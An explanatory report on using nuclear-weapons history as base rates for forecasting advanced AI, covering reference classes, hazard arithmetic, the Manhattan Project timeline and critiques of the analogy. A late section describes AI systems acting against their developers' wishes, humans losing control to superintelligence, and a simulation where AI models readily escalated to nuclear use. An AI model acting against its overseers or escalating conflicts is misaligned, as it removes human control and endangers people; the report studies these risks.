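# Nuclear weapons as a source of base rates for forecasting advanced AI

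## Reference classes, base rates and the nuclear record in outline

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, per case or per year. Insurers use base rates to set premiums, and doctors use them to estimate how long patients with a given illness will live. Advanced AI has no such past cases, so people who forecast when it will arrive, how fast it will spread and what harm it may do sometimes borrow figures from an older technology, often nuclear weapons.

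The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes the kind of question for which forecasters seek base rates. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The survey also asked about a disaster that AI directly causes and that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a disaster at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

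No AI catastrophe on that scale has ever happened, so forecasters have no cases to count. They can still estimate a probability by reasoning from how AI systems work and who controls them, or by looking at something similar with a longer history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and in that time people have built them, copied them, mishandled them, nearly fired them by mistake and signed treaties about them.

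### The outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Someone predicting the sales of a new novel knows about the book itself (its author, style and plot) and may also know how novels in general sell. The general sales figures are base-rate data. They come from a reference class, which is a set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to the new case to help predict it. The outside view starts from how cases in the reference class usually turn out, while the inside view starts from the details of the new case.

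Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, illustrates the difference with an embarrassing experience of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. About a year in, the members privately wrote down how long the rest would take, and their guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other such teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figure a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of the answer. But Fox could draw on quite a few teams that had done much the same job, while a forecaster who uses nuclear weapons to predict AI has few cases, and they are not much like AI.

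Base rates need not replace knowledge of the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine the two, in which the forecaster makes an intuitive guess and then pulls it toward the average of the class:

estimate = class average + r × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, 0 if the forecaster's impressions have been worthless and 1 if they have been perfect. Suppose that an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, that books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and that r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. Later writers turned this correction into reference class forecasting, a standard method for planners. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes it as moving the best guess toward the class average and widening the margin of error toward the spread of the class. An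 editor can estimate r from old sales forecasts, but there is no such record of scored predictions about AI catastrophes, so the weight on the base rate there is a judgment.

A broad reference class, such as "all new technologies", contains thousands of cases, most of them harmless, that may have little in common. A narrower class, such as "weapons that several great powers raced to invent", fits better but contains very few. Nuclear weapons alone are a single case, although some things within that case happened more than once. Only one country was first to the bomb, but nine now have it, and crises and accidents recurred over decades. Some nuclear base rates therefore rest on more examples than others, but all the examples come from one technology and many come from the same rivalry.

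Kahneman and Tversky thought that many prediction problems were "essentially unique", with little or no base-rate data, and gave the date of a cure for leukemia as an example. As a partial remedy, they suggested changing the quantity being predicted. The costs of two unlike development projects are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets may be easier. Similarly, instead of asking how often AI kills a tenth of humanity, a forecaster can ask how often people in charge of a very dangerous technology have come close to disaster. There are data on the second question, though they may be of little use in answering the first.

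*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends the outside view as much more likely to produce a realistic estimate, but allows that it may fail on extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedent. This is a small exception for a bridge or a railway, but for AI it may be most of what the forecaster wants to know. Kahneman and Tversky answered this sort of complaint by arguing that a fallible forecaster who insists on predicting exceptional outcomes will catch a few of them only by wrongly announcing many others. Their answer is a good one for a publisher with hundreds of books, but it has less force where a single missed catastrophe would do far more harm than a series of false alarms.

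Some forecasters would deny that borrowing from nuclear history counts as taking the outside view. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people have stretched the term to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts and distrust of strange ideas, and guesses that only about 20% of its uses involve a reference class. He quotes someone who argued that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen human-level AI arrive. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the method works best where experience is plentiful. He would call a comparison with a small sample and looser similarities an analogy. By that standard, much of the reasoning from nuclear weapons to AI is analogy, and putting a number on it can make it look more reliable than it is.

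### Why forecasters reach for the bomb

The appeal of the comparison is still understandable. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that the people who built the bomb knew from the start how much it would matter, which is rare among inventions. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one, so historians can compare several programmes with the same goal, and they have studied them closely. The bomb could also cause a catastrophe, and together these features make it clearly resemble AI as many of AI's developers describe it. Ord also lists differences: AI is not itself a weapon, the world is not on the brink of total war, and companies may do much of the work that governments did in the 1940s.

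*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works on the comparison and found that many use nuclear history for concepts, warnings and policy ideas. These uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, but using nuclear base rates to forecast AI does.

In this report, "advanced AI" means artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the general-purpose models that lead up to it. The term covers both because the number of years from discovery to bomb bears on when AGI might arrive, while figures for nuclear accidents bear just as much on the models that companies run before then. The report uses the demanding definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under that definition, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in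 every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050.

### Fission, fissile material and deterrence

Nuclear fission happens when a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which grows exponentially if each fission causes more than one new fission. According to Ord, the number of split nuclei must rise by more than 20 orders of magnitude between the first fission and a useful explosion. If each fission caused two more, growth by a factor of 10 to the 20th power would take about 67 doublings.

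Only certain substances, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction, and making them was most of the work. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the fissile form, uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers have to separate the two using the tiny difference in their mass. Uranium with a raised share of uranium-235 is called enriched uranium. Separation took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

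The other route uses a nuclear reactor, where a controlled chain reaction turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it, which is far cheaper than separating uranium isotopes. But a plutonium weapon is harder to build. A uranium bomb can fire one piece of metal into another down a barrel. In plutonium the chain reaction starts too early for that, so explosives must crush a ball of it inward from all sides with great precision. Either route requires large, unusual plants. Other states can look for these plants, track their output or refuse to sell parts for them, and this affected how fast the bomb spread and what could be verified under arms control agreements.

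Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. A state that might gain by striking first holds back because it expects to lose more when the other side strikes back. When each of two states could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, strategists call this mutual assured destruction. If deterrence explains why no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that record depends partly on a particular arrangement between armed states, and a base rate drawn from those years applies less well to a technology without that arrangement. Deterrence also depends on forces that can retaliate, sometimes within minutes, which is why a false alarm can be so dangerous.

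### Annual probability and hazard rate

Many nuclear figures are rates, and annual probabilities are easy to confuse with hazard rates. The annual probability of an event is the chance that it happens at least once in a given year. The hazard rate is the expected number of events per unit of time if conditions stay the same. If events occur independently at a steady hazard rate h per year, the annual probability p is 1 − e^(−h). The two are nearly equal for rare events, so a hazard rate of 0.01 per year gives an annual probability of 0.995%. The gap widens as events become more frequent. If accidents happen twice a year on average, the hazard rate is 2 per year, but the chance of at least one in a given year is about 86%.

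To get from one year to many, it is simplest to work with the chance that nothing happens. If the annual probability is p, a year passes without the event with probability 1 − p, and n such years pass in a row with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

P(at least one event in n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An event with a 1% annual probability has about a 55% chance of happening at least once in 80 years, because the chance of getting through all 80 years without one is 0.99^80, or about 45%. Adding up eighty 1% risks would give 80%, which is too high because it counts futures with two or more events more than once. The opposite mistake is to treat a 1% annual risk as something that will not happen. Kahneman and Tversky noticed this in builders' schedules, where each possible delay is unlikely but the chance of at least one may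 be substantial, and people are poor at combining the probabilities intuitively.

The formula assumes that p is the same every year, but forecasters often don't believe that. In the AI forecasts from 2026, the median chance of catastrophe rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050, which implies roughly 0.2% a year, and then from 5% to 10% over the next half-century, which implies roughly 0.1% a year. These are medians across many people, so perhaps no single expert holds exactly this view, but a constant rate would still misdescribe the median forecasts.

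Uncertainty about p also changes the result. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual probability is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. The average is 1%, but the chance of an event within 80 years is about 40%, compared with 55% if p were known to be 1%. The chance is lower because there is a 50% probability that the event never happens over any period.

### The figures and their definitions

This arithmetic needs a starting value for p, and people derive different values from the same history. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated, among other things, the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Most of those who gave a base rate said zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon and got one or two events in 77 years,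 depending on whether they counted the two bombings separately. Some excluded the Second World War as an outlier and returned to zero. One team remarked that such choices could change the final estimate by a factor of ten or more.

The same trouble affects the other figures that forecasters take from nuclear history.

| Nuclear figure | Question of definition on which it turns | AI forecast that might borrow it |
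|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to bomb (Ord counts 6.5 years from the discovery of fission) | Does the clock start with the scientific discovery or with a government's decision to build? | Time from a key breakthrough to AGI |
| Pace of spread to other states | Does a state acquire the bomb when it first tests one, or when it has a weapon it could use? | How long the leading developer stays ahead |
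| Years without use in war | Does the record begin before or after the bombings of 1945, and do they count as one event or two? | Chance that people refrain from using a dangerous capability |
| Frequency of near misses | How close to nuclear use must an event have come? | Chance that a serious AI incident turns into a catastrophe |
| Frequency of weapons accidents | How serious must an accident be, and is the rate per year or per weapon? | Rate of accidents at AI developers |
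| Time to reach arms control agreements | Does the clock run from the first proposal or from formal talks, and does it stop at signature or when the treaty takes effect? | Time to reach an international agreement on AI |

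## When a nuclear figure can be carried over to AI

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949, four years after the United States. That gap depended on how long Soviet engineers needed to build a reactor, how much Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project and how badly Stalin wanted a bomb. It helps predict how far the second country to build AGI will be behind the first only if similar factors will determine that delay.

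A figure carries over on one of two conditions. Either the process that produced it also operates in AI, or the forecaster knows which way the difference pushes the number and can correct for it. Checking this takes three steps:

1. Name the mechanism behind the figure.
2. Ask whether AI has that mechanism.
3. If AI lacks it, say whether the figure is too high or too low for AI.

Forecasters often know the direction of an error but not its size, in which case they can use the nuclear figure as a limit but not as a best guess. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. If the only relevant difference were that software is easier to copy than a plutonium plant, four years would be the longest a second country should need to catch up in AI. But if the leader also kept its rivals from buying advanced chips, and did so more effectively than anyone kept the Soviet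 Union from getting uranium, that would lengthen the gap. Forecasters would then have to measure both effects before they could use four years as an estimate or a limit.

### Trying the test on electricity

Electricity took decades to transform the economy, and some people expect AI to be just as slow. Iskander Rehman, in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that technologies with many uses can take decades to spread. Much of their effect comes only after further inventions and after people adapt. Electricity was also slow because utilities first had to build power stations and run wires to homes and factories.

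AI users mostly don't have to wait for wiring, since they can use a new model on phones and computers they already own. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release and 100 million within months. The electricity figure is therefore far too long for forecasting when people will have access to a new AI system. It is more useful for forecasting when AI will raise output across the economy, because companies still have to reorganise their work around AI. It may be somewhat too long for that as well, since AI could do part of the reorganising.

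### What scholars take from nuclear history

Few people who compare AI with nuclear weapons go through steps like these, because most of them are not looking for numbers. For her review, Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that paired AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and checked reference lists for more. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. A search like this will miss many people who considered the comparison and found it unhelpful, so the 43 works she found do not measure how widely scholars accept it.

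The works comparing AI with nuclear technology fall into four groups. Some study how governments and scientists first dealt with a dangerous new technology in the 1940s. Others use Cold War strategy to think about rivalry between AI powers. Many propose international institutions and agreements, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The most recent works deal with domestic safety regulation and mostly look at nuclear power stations and their rules on liability and incident reporting. Reactors and missiles have very different safety records, so forecasters who use "the nuclear analogy" may be drawing on quite different data.

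Hatz also collected the similarities and differences that authors name. AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter greatly to states and could cause harm on a global scale. The differences are that AI is software, it is advancing unusually fast, companies lead its development, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has brought countries to agree on its dangers. Most of the similarities concern how much is at stake, but nuclear base rates depend heavily on how people made, copied and controlled the bomb, which is where most of the differences lie. The similarities are therefore a weaker reason to apply nuclear base rates to AI than their number suggests.

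Despite these differences, nuclear history can still supply concepts, warnings and policy ideas, which are the uses Hatz defends. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which rival states hold back from rushing to build superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Governments in the 1940s also seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body, as in the Baruch Plan, which makes similarly bold proposals for AI easier to raise.

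Hatz considers it a useful lesson to discover that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ. But a difference that makes a nuclear base rate unreliable for AI leaves the forecaster with a worse estimate or, at best, a limit.

Warnings sometimes contain numerical estimates that are easy to miss. Hatz reports that Ord opposes leaving AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive, because he expects secrets to leak even from a project as tightly guarded as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Ord also expects the leaks to come at a rate similar to those from the wartime programmes, which carries a nuclear figure over to AI. The wartime leaks came from spies inside the project, and AI companies can have those too. Rehman, in the Modern War Institute essay, adds that American AI companies keep vital infrastructure and staff outside secure government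 sites, where they are more exposed to espionage. The wartime rate is therefore probably too low for AI. Ord's advice still holds, because faster leaks would leave even less time for late safety work.

### The case against the comparison

Critics of the analogy mostly object to copying nuclear treaties and agencies, but their arguments also apply to borrowed figures. They point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls treating AI as a class of weapons a "category error". According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), nuclear weapons have only military value, so there is little economic reason to build them, whereas AI promises both military advantage and profit. Klyman and Piliero add that bomb-making requires steps with no peaceful purpose, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade, but the same AI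 model that helps chemists design drugs might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for decades, but these weapons had few other uses, so that record probably overstates how long people would leave a profitable AI capability alone.

AI is also intangible. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the system that slowed the spread of the bomb as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, but people smuggle them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Once a developer has released a model openly, nobody can recall the copies. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little more training on dangerous data. This suggests that AI will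 spread faster than the bomb did.

Companies build most AI. They produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. In the United States, a Personnel Reliability Program vets the people who work with nuclear weapons. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), recommends similar care with powerful AI but expects incentives to rush deployment and cut corners on testing to make this difficult. If he is right, accident rates from nuclear forces are likely to underestimate accident rates at AI companies.

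The speed of AI development is a problem mainly for carrying over figures about treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI may change substantially during a single negotiation. An AI treaty might take as many years to negotiate as nuclear treaties did, and the systems it covers could be obsolete by then. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules.

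People also disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to need a treaty. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that some experts see little hard scientific evidence that it threatens human existence. This matters because states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections out of a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, as Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate over AI would be similarly convinced of its danger. A forecaster estimating how long governments will take to start negotiating cannot assume this, and if they are not convinced, the nuclear figure is probably too short. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* adds that leaders feel less urgency about controlling a technology when its harms are intangible.

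The most damaging objection for forecasters may concern thresholds. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. It is therefore much less clear what date to record for a country's acquisition of AI than for its first nuclear test. Finke's estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones can't be compared directly with the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests. The seven months measure the distance between two competitors who both keep improving, while the four years measure the wait for one event. To compare them, a forecaster would have to choose a level of AI performance and ask how long the follower takes to reach it. The commentary allows that superintelligence could create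 a sharp threshold if whoever had it first gained a lasting advantage.

### What defenders reply

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks critics often compare AI with a simplified nuclear past. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she argues that nuclear technology came with no clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. States had to negotiate one, and most crises over the spread of the bomb were disputes about where it lay. She also considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread. Several of the people involved thought they couldn't stop it, and founding the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade.

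The threshold was also less obvious at the time than it is in hindsight. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the Soviet test in 1949, but Panda notes that analysts argued over whether they came from a weapon, and that President Truman seems to have remained in disbelief well after that year.

These replies make the early nuclear age look more like AI today, but they do little to support using the nuclear figures for AI. If people at the time disputed what counted as a weapons programme, or whether a rival had the bomb, then the dates behind those figures are also less certain than they look in hindsight.

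*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) defends the comparison on the basis of consequences instead of physics, since both technologies could cause irreversible catastrophes. That is a good reason to read nuclear history, but equally dangerous technologies can spread at very different speeds. The paper itself names the speed of AI's spread as the key difference and warns that treaties may be too slow to keep up.

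Whether a nuclear figure can be carried over depends on the kind of AI being forecast. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. He uses genetic engineering as the model for AI that is dangerous but easy to get, and the internet for AI that poses little risk. Vermeer uses these conditions to choose models of governance, but they also help in deciding where a nuclear base rate applies. A nuclear figure may fit the few developers who can afford to train a frontier model but be badly wrong for everyone who downloads a copy a year later.

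In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from the nuclear and AI policy communities, and in its summary it called the analogy "informative and incomplete". Critics of the analogy make the stronger case against using nuclear figures to forecast how fast AI will spread and how long agreements will take, but they have less to say about human error. Panda attributes the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba, largely to misperception, poor communication, bad incentives and organisational failings. AI companies and the governments that oversee them have all of these problems. The nuclear record of near misses and accidents is therefore more relevant to AI than the record of how the bomb spread, at least for harm that people cause by mistake.

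### A technology that can act on its own

AI can also do harm in a way that has no nuclear precedent. Rehman argues in the Modern War Institute essay that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of the alignment problem, the difficulty of keeping a very capable system's values and actions compatible with what its owners want. Nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. Even the doomsday machine that people feared in the Cold War was a crude device with no will of its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar distinction. An AI race could end with a rival ahead or with a war, as past arms races could, but it could also end with humans losing control of the future to systems far more intelligent than they are.

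The effect on a base rate is easiest to see with hazard rates, which add together when they measure separate kinds of event. For AI catastrophes,

h(total) = h(people) + h(system)

where h(people) covers disasters that people cause through misuse or error, and h(system) covers those that begin with an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. Nuclear history has evidence only about h(people). It contains no case of a warhead pursuing a plan of its own, but a warhead cannot do that, so the absence of cases is no sign that such events would be rare in AI. Suppose that a forecaster takes h(people) from the nuclear record as 0.01 per year and that h(system) is really 0.02. The true total is three times the borrowed figure, and no amount of nuclear data would reveal the mistake.

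Forecasters can treat a nuclear rate as a minimum for AI only if h(people) is no lower for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might be less prone than people to the emotions and misjudgements that distort decisions, and that it could help states monitor arms control agreements. If AI prevented enough human mistakes, the total could fall below the nuclear rate even with the new danger added.

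A record of human restraint is also less relevant if AI systems take over decisions that people used to make. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which AI models played out simulated nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use in a conflict, were used in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached strategic nuclear threats. The models mostly discussed such weapons as instruments and showed little sign of a taboo. However, they faced none of the danger that people face in a real crisis, and the paper suggests that they may have absorbed Cold War writing that treats tactical weapons as usable. This is weak evidence about what AI would do in a real crisis, but it is a reason not to assume that AI would be as cautious as people have been since 1945.

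The table gives the likely error from each feature of AI taken alone. Where several features affect the same figure in opposite directions, the net error is unknown.

| Feature of AI | Nuclear figure it disturbs | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Has many profitable everyday uses | Years without use in war | Overstates how long people will leave a dangerous capability alone |
| Is software that people can copy or steal | Pace of spread to other states | Lead times too long |
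| Gains value gradually as performance improves | Time from discovery to bomb; pace of spread | Unknown until the forecaster chooses a level of performance to count as success |
| Comes mainly from competing companies | Frequency of weapons accidents | Probably too low, because competition rewards early release |
| Changes quickly | Time to reach arms control agreements | Too short, if negotiators have to keep revising the terms |
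| Poses disputed and less visible risks | Time to reach arms control agreements | Too short, because governments feel less urgency |
| Can act against its developers' wishes | Frequency of near misses and of accidents | Too low, unless AI also prevents many human mistakes |
| Can make decisions in place of people | Years without use in war | Overstates restraint, if AI systems are readier to escalate |

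## From the discovery of fission to the first bomb

The United States exploded the first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Forecasters who ask how long the bomb took can agree on that end date, but several starting dates are plausible, and the longest resulting interval is more than four times the shortest.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, had the idea of a neutron chain reaction in September 1933, but he did not know which element could sustain one. The German chemist Otto Hahn supplied the answer in December 1938 by discovering fission in uranium. It was still unclear whether a bomb would be small enough to carry and cheap enough to build. In Britain, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls concluded in February 1940 that it could be both, and a government committee code-named MAUD reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

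The American decision also has more than one date. President Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that were started by mistake. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts Roosevelt's tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval in December of that year. Ord dates the start to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the work received top wartime priority.

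| Clock starts with | Date | Time to Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea of a chain reaction | September 1933 | 11 years 10 months |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| Frisch and Peierls's estimate | February 1940 | 5 years 5 months |
| MAUD report | July 1941 | 4 years |
| Roosevelt's first approval | October 1941 | 3 years 9 months |
| Groves's appointment | September 1942 | 2 years 10 months |
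| Roosevelt's final approval | December 1942 | 2 years 7 months |

The bottom three rows give the American project time, the time from a state's decision to build a bomb to its first test or working device.

Even the discovery of fission is an imprecise starting point. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize partly for this supposed discovery. Physicists had the evidence for four years before anyone understood it. If AI's equivalent of fission has already happened, researchers may not have recognised it either.

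### Why it took six and a half years

Ord breaks the bomb down into prerequisites and grades their difficulty. A step was easy if almost every major power could manage it within a year, and extreme if it took many years of research around the world or the largest industrial project anyone had attempted. Every programme needed fission, the chain reaction and a major political commitment, and could then choose between uranium and plutonium.

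Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was easy to think of, and Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all did so independently within about a week. The uranium bomb was also fairly easy to design. But implosion, which uses explosives to crush plutonium, was so hard that Ord doubts the Americans would have managed it in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

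Some programmes lost years over steps that were not hard. British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out for reactors. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found their mistake and had to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. For two years, the Americans considered only slow neutrons for a uranium bomb, until British scientists told them to use fast ones. A slow-neutron bomb would have blown itself apart before much of its uranium had split.

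The longest American delay was political. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, urging Roosevelt to support atomic research. The letter led to a badly run committee with very little money. When the British sent over the MAUD report, the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed for action. The programme spent about $15 million in the three years before Groves took over and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

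With a better committee, the bomb might have come sooner, though probably not by the full three years, because scientists spent part of that time making discoveries the project needed, including plutonium. The war, however, sped the project up. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that fear of a German bomb brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since the United States would have struggled to justify the expense in peacetime. On that estimate, the bomb would otherwise have arrived about sixteen years after the discovery of fission. The decade is a guess, but it is longer than the entire interval from fission to the bomb that forecasters use as a base rate.

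The American programme was also the fastest of the five wartime programmes, and the German and Japanese programmes never produced a bomb. Six years and seven months is therefore closer to the shortest time in which a country could have built the bomb than to a typical time.

### How large the effort was

Ord puts the project's peak spending, in 1944, at about 0.4% of American GDP. In one passage he instead gives a two-thousandth of GDP, an eighth as much, which looks like a slip. Stine also arrives at 0.4% of GDP for the peak year, or 1% of federal spending. Both use the same official history, so their agreement supports Ord's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the underlying accounts.

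The workforce figures come from a once-secret personnel report. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found 125,310 employees at the peak, about 0.2% of the American labour force, which agrees with Ord. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives about 130,000. Far more people worked on the bomb over the whole project, because conditions were bad and workers kept leaving. Wellerstein assumes monthly turnover of about 17% and estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or 0.9% of the labour force. Ord's total of 500,000 comes from Wellerstein, so it does not independently confirm his estimate.

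Scientific work was only about 8% of the cost. Ord warns that dollar figures understate how hard this work was, because no country could have found many more elite physicists during the war at any price. He distinguishes "insight", sudden progress by very talented people, from "grind", steady progress that money and ordinary labour can buy. Enriching uranium was mostly grind, while implosion depended heavily on insight.

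### What experts expected

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, said publicly that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper, found it irritating, and thought of the chain reaction within days. Rutherford repeated the claim until he died in 1937, although there is some evidence that he privately took atomic weapons seriously and wanted to discourage people from working on them.

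Niels Bohr was closer to being right. In 1939 he said that nobody could build a bomb "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". He later joked that the Manhattan Project had proved him right, but the project's sites covered only 0.02% of the country's land.

Once scientists had a mechanism to calculate with, their estimates of the physics improved quickly. Their estimates of cost remained far too low.

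| Estimate | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, May 1939: uranium-235 needed | 13 tons, with a neutron reflector | About 51 kg | About 250 times too high |
| Frisch and Peierls, February 1940: uranium-235 needed | A pound or two | About 51 kg | More than 50 times too low |
| MAUD report, July 1941: uranium-235 needed | 10 kg | About 51 kg | About 5 times too low |
| MAUD report: explosive power | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons | Nearly 4 times too low |
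| MAUD report: cost of the uranium plant | $20 million | At least $870 million | More than 40 times too low |
| MAUD report: running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | $97 million | About 70 times too low |
| Original American budget, 1942 to 1944 | $148 million | $1.3 billion | About 9 times too low |

The 51 kg figure is the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. Ord notes that the bomb would have worked with less than half as much, so the low estimates of the uranium needed were more accurate than they look, and Perrin's was less accurate. The budget comes from Stine, who compares it with the $2.2 billion the project had cost by the end of 1946. The table instead uses spending for 1942 to 1944 alone, from official accounts that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article.

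Germany may have made the most accurate forecast of how long a bomb would take. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists estimated in 1942 that it would take three or four years. The United States, with far more money and labour, took just under three years from Groves's appointment. The German estimate helped persuade Hitler not to try, because it meant a bomb would come too late for the war.

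Ord concludes that a prominent expert's flat dismissal of a technology is weaker evidence than people tend to think. But people remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong, and nobody collects the dismissals that were right. The estimates made after 1939 are more instructive for AI. Physicists could calculate a critical mass years before they had enough uranium to test it. AI researchers have no comparable calculation of how much computing power AGI would need, so their forecasts may not improve in the same way.

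### How big a jump the bomb was

In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures this jump in years of progress. It fits an exponential trend to the best explosives from gunpowder up to 1942 and estimates that, at that pace, reaching the power of Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, would have taken about 7,000 years. An improvement of more than 2,000 times over that period implies a trend of only about 0.11% a year. Under other assumptions about the trend, the jump still represents over 3,000 years of progress.

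The jump disappears when AI Impacts measures explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an additional Fat Man cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,400 per ton. Including development costs, the first nine bombs averaged $111,000 per ton. AI Impacts considers this evidence weak, partly because its prices for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. Still, the same weapon could be thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight and no better than TNT per dollar, so a forecaster who expects a sudden jump in AI has to specify which measure will jump.

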